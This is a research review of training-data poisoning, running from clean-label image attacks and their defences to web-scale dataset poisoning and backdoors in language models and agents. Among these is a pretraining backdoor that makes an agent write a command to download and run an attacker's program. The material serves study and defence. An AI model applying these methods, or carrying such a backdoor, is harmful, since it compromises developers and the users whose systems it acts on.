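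This works because the last layer of a network is a linear classifier. Suppose a positive score means "ship", and two poisoned ships score 2 and 6. If the target's features lie a quarter of the way from the first poison to the second, its score is $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 6 = 3$, so the network also classifies it as a ship. Any linear classifier that classifies both poisons as ships will do the same, even if the target is far from each of them. With more poisons, the target can lie anywhere in the region they enclose. Zhu and colleagues optimised the poisons on up to 18 substitute networks at once to make this likely on a network they can't inspect.

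In the main test, the victim trained a new last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and five of the ship images (1% of the total) were poisons. The attacker wanted a particular frog image classified as a ship, and Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with 50 different frogs. They used eight network designs, including two for which the attacker had no substitute. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time on any design, while the convex polytope attack succeeded close to half the time or more on most of them.

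When the victim retrained all the layers, the success rate fell almost to zero. Surrounding the target in the features of several layers raised the success rate to over 60% for designs that the attacker had substitutes for, but the attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, a rather different design. These victims had also started from pretrained weights. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) described the method as very slow and proposed placing the target near the centre of the enclosed region instead of just anywhere inside it. Its success rate was about 50% higher for some victim networks.

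### Training from scratch

A network that starts from random weights has no fixed features for an attacker to aim at. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) returned to the bilevel problem, which Muñoz-González and colleagues had tried to solve by differentiating through a long stretch of training. MetaPoison instead calculates how a small change to the poison's pixels would affect the network's output on the target just two training steps later, and adjusts the pixels accordingly.

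Looking further ahead would add numerical error and fit the poison too closely to one training run. The victim's starting weights and the order of its training images are random, so the attacker needs poison that works on many runs. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged the calculation over 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restarted them from new random weights.

MetaPoison reached 100% success in a repeat of Shafahi and colleagues' test on a pretrained network, using about 25 poisoned images among 50,000 and without blending the target image into them. Against networks trained from scratch, 500 poisoned images (1%) succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never worked in this setting. Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a network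 without revealing its design. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time, though they trained only 20 networks at each poison level.

The same method can stop a network from recognising a chosen target. Huang and colleagues imagine a person who submits altered photographs of themselves so that a face-recognition system later fails to identify them. In their test on CIFAR-10, the network misclassified a target bird or aeroplane in at least 95% of runs, but they had poisoned every training image in the target's class, or 10% of the dataset.

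Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a much cheaper method called gradient matching. If the attacker could put the target itself into the training set with the wrong label, each training step would push the network towards that label. The direction of this push is the gradient of the loss. The attacker can't add a mislabelled image, but can alter correctly labelled ones until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. If $g_t$ is the gradient for the mislabelled target and $g_p$ the combined gradient for the poisons, the attacker minimises

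$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

which is zero when the two directions are identical and 1 when they are at right angles. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the directions stay sufficiently aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step the victim takes to fit the poisoned data also moves the network towards the attacker's goal. The attacker calculates the alignment for only one trained network, so nothing guarantees that it will last through a different training run, but in a test on CIFAR-10 it stayed positive throughout.

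The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 for victims trained from scratch with 1% poison. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255 for the small network and 16 for ResNet-18.

| Attack | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| Bullseye polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |

These figures come from ten targets and eight victims per target, and they depend on the set-up. A benchmark published in 2021 retested several of the earlier attacks under the same conditions and found that they almost never worked on networks trained from scratch. Ordinary data augmentation, in which the developer randomly shifts and flips the training images, also cut gradient matching's success rate from 100% to 32.5% in one test. The rate rose back to 91.25% when the attacker applied similar shifts and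 flips while making the poison.

Gradient matching was the first targeted attack to work on a network trained from scratch on the full ImageNet, which has over a million images. It took less than four hours on one graphics processor, whereas MetaPoison would have taken an estimated 500 days or more. Gradient matching is faster because it needs only one pretrained network and processes only the images to be poisoned. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and each pixel value changed by at most 8 out of 255, it succeeded 80% of the time. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size, and all the poison had the same label, so this 0.05% was about half of one class, which an outsider would find hard to supply. Against Google's service, with 0.1% poison and larger alterations, the attacker's label ranked first in only one of five runs, although it was in the top five every time.

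### Backdoors with correct labels

Each of these attacks targets one known image. A backdoor works on many images, but correct labels make it harder to plant. In the previous section's SVM example, the trigger got a large weight because that weight removed the loss on the mislabelled examples. If the attacker instead uses examples that belong to the positive class and already score 2, the loss is already zero, so the best weight for the trigger is also zero, however many examples there are. Similarly, a neural network can recognise a dog from the dog itself, so training does little to make it associate a mark in the corner with the label "dog".

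Turner and colleagues confirmed on CIFAR-10 that a backdoor is much harder to plant when the poisoned images are correctly labeled. Only 75 mislabeled images (0.15% of the training set) were enough to plant a strong backdoor. When the labels were correct, even 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the target class, gave an attack success rate above 50% for only one of the ten classes.

They solved this by making the poisoned images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. In the SVM example, an alteration that lowers a score from 2 to −1 creates a hinge loss of 2, which the SVM can remove by giving the trigger a weight of 2. For images, they used the small perturbations used in evasion attacks, calculated on a separate network, and kept them slight enough that people would still agree with the labels. The attack needed only 75 images to exceed 50% success on half of the classes, or about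 300 with a fainter trigger and data augmentation. Without the trigger, the loss on the poisoned images stayed high throughout training, which is good evidence that the network was relying on the trigger to classify them.

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a faint pattern across the whole picture to a large share of the images in one class. A network can detect the pattern easily, but a person can hardly see it, so the images stay as recognisable as before. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network. On MNIST, poisoning 30% of one digit's images (about 3% of the whole training set) made the network give that label to 49–73% of other digits with the pattern, depending on the digit. Doubling the pattern's strength at test time raised this to 77–88%. Success dropped quickly when the attacker poisoned less than 20% of the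 class. The traffic-sign results are harder to interpret because Barni and colleagues averaged them over only the seven classes on which the attack worked best.

Both of these attacks leave the trigger in the training images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* removed it by adapting feature collision. Each poison looks like an ordinary image of the target class, but its features resemble those of an image from another class with the trigger added. The network therefore learns to associate the trigger's features with the target class without training on the trigger itself. In two-class tests on ImageNet with 100 poisons, accuracy on triggered images fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, about the same as when the attacker used visible triggers and wrong labels. The attack therefore succeeded about 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a 20-class version, the attack got 69% of triggered images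 from one chosen class labelled as the target class, but only 31% when it had to work on every class.

Like feature collision, this attack weakens when the victim retrains more of the network. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 50.4% to 64.6% when the victim retrained three layers instead of one. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that the attack fails completely on networks trained from scratch. They replaced feature collision with gradient matching and produced the first hidden-trigger attack that works on such networks, including those trained on ImageNet and those the attacker can't inspect.

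### Filtering by neighbours

Defences that measure damage to overall accuracy, as RONI did for spam filters, are of little use here because these attacks cause almost none. But feature collision does leave a trace in feature space, where a poisoned frog image lies among aeroplanes but is still labelled as a frog.

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, filtered the training data by finding each image's $k$ nearest neighbours in the network's features and deleting the image if its label wasn't the most common one among them. Paudice and colleagues had used a similar rule to correct flipped labels. The number of neighbours has to be more than twice the number of poisons, or the poisons may outnumber the clean images around them.

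On CIFAR-10, the filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons (16 sets of 50) and only 0.6% of the clean images, and every attack failed. Deleting the images furthest from the centre of their class removed only 395 of the poisons. The filter also removed over 99% of convex polytope poisons, along with 4.3% of the clean images.

The newer attacks don't leave this trace. Huang and colleagues found that MetaPoison's images did not lie near the target in feature space, and Geiping and colleagues found that filters were little better than guessing at detecting gradient-matching poisons. In the latter group's tests, differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence, gave some protection. But bringing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

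### Cleaning from a few verified examples

*SAGE*, published in 2026, gives the defender a little more information. It assumes that an expert has examined a handful of training images and found some clean and some poisoned. The main CIFAR-10 tests used 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisons.

So few examples would not be enough to train a classifier, so the method trains a feature extractor on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, and then only compares images. Each suspect image $i$ gets the score

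$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is its similarity to verified image $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ sets how much the closest matches dominate. If the two poisons have weights of 4 and 3 and the clean images' weights add up to 5, the score is 7/12, or 0.58. The defender deletes every image that scores 0.5 or more.

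The researchers tested this on 500 poisons from each of three attacks. The table gives their results for gradient matching when each pixel value can change by up to 16. It includes Peri and colleagues' filter and two other defences: EPIC, which drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest, and Meta-Sift, which ranks images by how clean they seem.

| Defence | Poisons found | Images deleted | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
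|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| Neighbour filter | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |

SAGE found far more of the poisoned images than the others did, and it did about as well against feature collision and bullseye polytope. Nearly half of the images it deleted were clean, but those clean images made up less than 1% of the training set.

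The last two columns are less convincing. The neighbour filter deleted only 0.5% of the images and left 461 poisons in place, yet accuracy fell by almost five points and the attack nearly stopped working. Deleting so little data is unlikely to have caused either change. The researchers may have trained the defended networks differently from the undefended one, which could also explain some of SAGE's apparent protection and some of its loss of accuracy.

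SAGE was less effective on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It found about half of the poisons and reduced bullseye polytope's successes from six in 20 trials to two. It was also less effective against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, lowering their success rates from around 90% to between 13% and 46%. When the verified clean images were a random sample instead of two per class, SAGE deleted roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

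A real defender would have the most trouble finding the first two poisons. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images with correct labels. A forensic investigation after an attack might provide confirmed examples, but by then the attacker may already have succeeded once.

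## Web-scraped data and language models, 2021–2026

CIFAR-10's 50,000 images are few enough for people to check one by one. By 2021 developers were training models on hundreds of millions of images, or hundreds of billions of words, that software had collected from the open web. Nobody looked at most of this material, and anyone could write some of it by running a website or editing Wikipedia. Poisoned examples in such a dataset don't have to fool a human annotator, although they may have to get past automatic filters.

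Most earlier papers assumed that an attacker could get poisoned data into a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on ten popular image datasets and on Wikipedia.

### How much of a web dataset an outsider can change

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. The maintainers don't distribute the images themselves because of copyright, privacy and storage costs, so each user has to download them, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys an expired name can put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the user gets different data from what the maintainer saw.

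The table shows how exposed five of the datasets were. The last column gives the minimum share of images that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
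| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets were generally more vulnerable, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, roughly 41,000 images, for about $60 a year.

Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it to match images with text. They left the captions alone because a real attacker could not change them. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. In another test, it made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

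People were still downloading these datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought a few of the expired domains, served no images from them, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack and found none. In CC-3M, they found only one domain that had both visibly changed images and a new owner, and it was showing advertisements.

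Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on snapshots that the site publishes twice a month. Volunteers revert many malicious edits within minutes, but an edit that is live when the article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict when each article would be copied, and estimated that well-timed edits could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

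The researchers made no edits themselves, and based the 6.5% estimate on 18 months of records of how quickly editors reverted changes. They call it conservative, but it leaves out the rate limits and bans that would stop anyone from editing so many articles. The figure is in effect the average chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot, so it is much better evidence about an attack on a few chosen articles than about how much of Wikipedia anyone could poison.

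After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, those of six datasets published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the exact contents of each image. The most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Any change to an image changes its hash, so the tool can discard altered images, but it also discards harmless images that a site has resized or saved in another format. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets published after the paper's first release came without hashes.

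For Wikipedia, they recommended visiting articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot while trusted moderators correct it. A day's delay would catch about 90% of the edits that editors eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Neither remedy works for a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original to compare with and no moderators.

### Early language-model experiments, 2020–2024

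A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers pretrain it on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples, a stage now usually called post-training. Pretraining is expensive, so the first experiments poisoned the fine-tuning data. Those experiments used models that were small by current standards, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

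*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) attacked a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Like MetaPoison, its method estimates how a small change to the poison would affect the model after a little more training. Adding 50 poisoned examples to 67,439 clean ones caused the model to classify 49% of negative sentences about a certain film as positive, and lowered its accuracy on other sentences by at most 0.1 percentage points. None of the 50 examples mentioned the film, so searching the training data for its title would not have found them. When the poisoned examples did mention the film, the attack succeeded every time. The defences tested could easily find about half of the poison, but finding 90% required inspecting a large part of the training set.

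Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, showed that poisoning the training data for some tasks can affect a model's behaviour on others. They trained models to follow written instructions for many tasks and poisoned only some of those tasks. With 100 mislabelled examples, about 2% of the training set, a 3-billion-parameter model judged 92.8% of negative texts containing a chosen phrase to be positive, across 13 tasks it had never trained on. With 100 correctly labelled examples, the rate was 55.6%. Deleting the 6.3% of examples that the model fitted worst removed half of the poison and reduced the rate to 35.2%, but also lowered accuracy by 3%.

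Wan and colleagues also compared model sizes, with mixed results. The model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of these errors as one with 770 million. But in a second attack, meant to spoil the output on any task, scores fell by an average of 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 points for the largest, which had 11 billion parameters.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first researchers to poison pretraining data and then test the finished chatbot. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and human preferences. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, another used a trigger to make it repeat private text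 from its prompt, and the third biased it towards certain products or false facts without any trigger. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to switch off the model's refusals, did not persist through safety training. The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens, or about one million, were poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically supply 0.1% of the training data. They multiply Carlini's estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia by Wikipedia's share of their training set and get about 0.27%. This figure is optimistic for the attacker, since it assumes an attempt to vandalise all of Wikipedia during one snapshot.

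### 250 documents

Like most researchers, Zhang and colleagues measured poison as a fraction of the training data. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed fraction means more poison. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 12 million poisoned tokens for a training set of 12 billion tokens, and 260 million for one of 260 billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the amount of poison has to grow with the training set.

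They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing, so the training sets ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount, so the smallest training set had 6 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

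The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure the effect, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and an increase of 50 indicated noticeably worse text. The increase was over 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

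The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. All the models acquired the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents, although by then the largest had trained on about 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

"Near-constant" is a fair but rough description, because Souly and colleagues tried only three numbers of documents. The minimum number needed was between 100 and 250 at each model size, so it could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest without being detected. The results do rule out growth in proportion to the training set, which would have been about 22-fold.

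Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, so they also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from saved copies. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Strings that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor at first, but rarely did after more training on clean data.

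The number 250 probably doesn't carry over to other behaviours. In one Pythia test, the German backdoor became strong after four training steps made up entirely of poisoned examples, about 4,000 in total. Some of the difference may come from packing so much poison into each step, which Souly and colleagues found inefficient.

Their fine-tuning tests used a more dangerous backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three kinds of examples: harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer, an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger and with a refusal, and a varying amount of harmless material. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

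Souly and colleagues got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. The German backdoor passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The formulas they fitted to these results imply that 100 times as much data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by about 11% for Llama and 17% for GPT-3.5-turbo, although they warn that other formulas could fit as well. The size of each training step had a much larger effect, and reducing it raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

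The result that attracted the most attention, for pretraining from scratch, concerns a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when it sees a trigger. Few attackers would want this backdoor, because it is a nuisance but doesn't steal data or help anyone commit a crime. Zhang and colleagues suggest that website owners might use such a trigger to stop chatbots from using their pages. A filter that looks for improbable text might catch the poisoned documents.

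Souly and colleagues also measured the gibberish immediately after pretraining, without turning the models into chatbots. For the German backdoor, they simulated post-training by training the models to answer German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. The test favoured the defence, because the training directly opposed what the backdoor did, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a complete attack that survives realistic post-training.

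### A backdoor that survives clean post-training

A year later, researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic tested a full training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from October that reached the news in November. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned (about 500,000 short documents). They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. This took three stages: imitating good examples, learning from preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on practical tasks.

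The backdoor made the agent write a command that would download and run a program of the attacker's choice. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put into something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could easily occur on that company's own computers without the attacker acting again after the poisoning.

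The table shows success rates after all three stages, averaged over three training runs. For the rates over 32 attempts, success means the agent wrote the command at least once.

| Parameters | File path, 32 attempts (range over runs) | File path, single attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
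| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent wrote the command, whether or not a computer ran it. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, rightly warned readers not to take 92.7% as the risk in a single run or conclude that commercial agents already have such backdoors.

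Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, success over 32 attempts was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor, because the poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%. The trigger also worked on file paths that were not in the poisoned data, so the models had learned a general pattern.

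In Hu and colleagues' controls, models trained without poison never wrote the command. Poisoned models never wrote it in response to ordinary requests, and they wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts when a harmless identifier replaced the rare string. But they describe this last test only for the rare-string tasks. Those tasks deliberately excluded requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural, while the file-path prompts were all requests of that kind. The large gap between the two triggers may therefore come partly from the tasks. Testing the same setup requests with a different company's name in the path would show how often they produce the command without the trigger.

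Poisoned documents that described the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose gave the 92.7% result, while imitation conversations that showed an agent following the rule reached only 3.2%. The more effective form is also harder for developers to filter out, because prose looks much more like normal web text.

The attack was far weaker with less poison. Hu and colleagues tested this on the largest model with the rare string, in one training run for each amount. Success over 32 attempts fell from 20.0% with 0.1% poison to 0.8% with 0.01%. It was 1.4% with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, and they attribute the small rise to chance. The same tasks without the trigger never produced the command.

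Hu and colleagues recommend that developers pay more attention to where pretraining text comes from. They cite a 2026 study by Victoria Graf and colleagues, which found that poisoned content can get into realistic web-crawl datasets. But a filter would have to catch nearly all of the poison, so Hu and colleagues have more confidence in controlling what an agent can do. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it few permissions, and require approval for risky commands. These measures work even if the developer doesn't know the trigger, because the attack must eventually run a command.

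### Poison count and model size

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly depends on model size, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models are more susceptible. The two groups varied different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text, whereas Hu and colleagues gave every model the same text and the same poison.

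Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays about the same when the model and its training set grow together. One possible explanation is that larger models pick up a rare pattern from fewer examples, but the extra clean text slightly weakens it, so the two effects roughly cancel out. With a fixed training set, only the first effect would remain, and larger models would be easier to poison. They suggest much the same explanation when they compare their results with earlier work on model size.

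The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. In the gibberish experiments, doubling or halving the clean text made little difference, so its weakening effect must be small, at least over that range. The effect of model size might also be small there, or it might not show because 250 documents already produced severe gibberish in every model. Souly and colleagues also measured success during and at the end of pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues found the clearest differences between model sizes after post-training. Larger models may be better at retaining a backdoor, or at applying it in a new format, even if they need no less poison to learn it.

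Hu and colleagues also didn't scale up their models the way developers usually do. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest got about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. Three sizes up to 4 billion parameters are limited evidence for predicting how much larger commercial models would behave, especially since one of Wan and colleagues' two attacks did less damage to the largest model they tested.

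The number of poisoned documents an attack needs can stay nearly constant as models grow and still be large. Hu and colleagues tested 2,500 documents containing about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents. The 250 documents reliably made a newly pretrained model produce gibberish, but the 2,500 made a finished agent write the harmful command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. To find out whether the number also stays constant for harmful behaviour, researchers would have to increase the clean text along with model size, keep the number of poisoned documents fixed, and measure success after full post-training.

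### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 a group of activists tried to start a mass campaign to poison web data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported that their project, Poison Fountain, asked website owners to help feed corrupted data to the programs that collect text for AI companies. On its website, the project called machine intelligence a threat to the human species and said, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed insider told *The Register* that the members worked for major US AI companies and that the data consisted of computer code with logic errors and other bugs.

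This account of the project's aims and methods comes from the project itself. Landymore reported no measured effect on any model and noted that nobody yet knew how many sites would take part or how easily companies could filter the material out. To show an effect, someone would have to find the data in a model's training set and compare that model with a similar one trained without it.

The finding that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor doesn't make the Poison Fountain campaign more likely to succeed, because Poison Fountain is an indiscriminate attack. Its buggy code is diluted by all the working code in the training set, and Carlini and colleagues note that modern neural networks tolerate large amounts of random error in their data.

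AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a trade-press report from August, describes a Reddit community devoted to data poisoning. The community started in January and had 46,000 followers. According to the report, misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The report gives no evidence that any model had trained on the false story, and AI search summaries often draw on web pages retrieved at search time, so this may not have been a training-set attack.

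## How to find the papers

A search for "data poisoning" misses much of the early literature, because the first researchers to attack training sets used other words for it. Researchers had attacked worm detectors, spam filters and SVMs by 2013. Yet in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, Qiu (2022) concluded that the field was relatively new, after searching Google Scholar for papers with "poisoning attack" and "supervised learning" in the title or abstract and finding none for 2013 to 2015, one for 2016 and 12 for 2021. Qiu's search of the full records for the same terms returned 3,789 results for 2013 alone, but many of those probably concern something else, so neither count is a good measure of how much work there was.

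### Search words by period

| Search word | Period and field | Papers it finds | Papers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| malicious errors, malicious noise | Learning theory, from 1985 | Kearns and Li; Blanc and colleagues | Attacks on working systems |
| shilling | Recommender systems, from 2004 | Lam and Riedl on fake profiles | Recommender attacks since 2016 that use the word "poisoning" |
| Bayesian poisoning | Anti-spam industry, about 2004–2006 | Graham-Cumming's review, and much work on evasion | Nelson and colleagues on SpamBayes |
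| noise injection | Worm detectors, 2006 | Perdisci and colleagues | *Paragraph* |
| allergy attack | Worm detectors, 2006–2007 | Chung and Mok | Attacks that hide a worm |
| delusive | Worm detectors, 2006 | *Paragraph* | Perdisci and colleagues |
| causative | Berkeley researchers, 2006–2011 | Barreno and colleagues | Most work by other groups |
| contamination | SVMs and robust statistics | Xiao and colleagues on SVMs | Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's ALFA |
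| adversarial label noise | SVMs, 2011–2015 | Biggio and colleagues (2011) | Attacks that add new examples |
| training-set attack | Machine teaching, from 2015 | Mei and Zhu | Nearly everything else |
| poisoning | All fields, from about 2012 | Most later indiscriminate and targeted attacks | The SpamBayes paper and much of the work on label noise |
| trojan | Neural networks, from 2013 | Geigel; Liu, Ma and colleagues | *BadNets* |
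| backdoor | Neural networks, from 2017 | *BadNets* and most other attacks with a trigger | Attacks without a trigger |

Some of these words also bring up unrelated work. Searching for "Trojan" returns papers on tampered computer chips, and "contamination" now returns many papers about test questions that leak into a model's training data. Adding the name of the attacked system, such as "spam filter" or "support vector machine", removes most of these unrelated papers.

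Searching abstracts for "poisoning" alone misses relevant papers. The word doesn't appear in the abstract of the SpamBayes paper by Nelson and colleagues. The 2011 abstract by Biggio and colleagues contains neither "poisoning" nor "flip", although the paper introduced label flipping. It describes an attacker who wants to "subvert" the learning process, a word also used in the title of the SpamBayes paper. The later SVM paper by Xiao and colleagues uses "label noise" in its abstract, probably because it appeared in a special issue on that topic. It helps to search for such words from the first few relevant abstracts too.

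### Three surveys

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* is the best starting point for the older work because it has a timeline of attacks beginning in 2006 and one of defences beginning in 2008. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) complements it with newer work, including attacks on language models at their several stages of training. The paper by Goldblum and colleagues is more useful for recommender systems, reinforcement learning and federated learning, in which many users' devices train one shared model.

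| | Goldblum and colleagues | *Wild Patterns Reloaded* | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
| Year in later citations | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Main subject | Attacks on training data in many applications | Attacks on models trained in one place, mostly for images | Attacks on deep learning, including language models |
| Defences | Yes | Yes, matched to attacks | No |
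| Notable gap | Recommender attacks before 2016 | Learning theory and shilling are absent from the timeline | Work on defences |

For defences, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* has a table that matches them to the attacks researchers tested them against. It lists around fifty defences against backdoors triggered by a small patch, but none against indiscriminate clean-label attacks computed by bilevel optimisation.

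Surveys differ on which attacks came first. Zhao and colleagues credit Barreno and colleagues with the first poisoning attacks, while *Wild Patterns Reloaded* also credits Perdisci and Newsome and their respective co-authors, who published in the same year. For the first targeted attack, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* names Koh and Liang's 2017 paper, while Goldblum and colleagues name a 2017 paper by Burkard and Lagesse. But the focused attack on SpamBayes, which blocked one chosen email, dates from 2008. When a survey calls an attack the first of its kind, it is therefore worth searching for earlier work under another name.

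Zhao and colleagues also include a table comparing their survey with 12 earlier ones. It is a convenient reading list, but a missing tick doesn't reliably mean that a survey omits a topic. For example, the table has no tick for Goldblum and colleagues under attack goals or generative attacks, but Goldblum and colleagues discuss both.

### A search procedure

1. Read two surveys that differ in date and scope, and write down every name they use for the attack.
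2. Choose a central paper and follow its references back, then do the same with the most relevant papers among them.
3. Follow citations forward with an index that lists later papers citing a given one, such as Google Scholar.
4. Search security venues and machine-learning venues separately, using the words of the period.
5. Confirm each record at the publisher's site and open the paper itself.
6. Stop when a full round of steps 2 to 4 adds no relevant paper.

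The fourth step matters because the two communities often published in different places. Barreno and colleagues presented their 2006 paper at a computer-security symposium, and the SpamBayes paper appeared at a security workshop. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. A few papers appeared at neither kind of venue; Barni and colleagues, for example, presented their clean-label backdoor at an image-processing conference.

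The stopping rule works only if each round of searching includes something new. Someone who repeated Qiu's search in five indexes might find nothing new in the last three and still have missed all the papers from 2006. Before stopping, it makes sense to try at least one unused word from the table and one community not yet searched.

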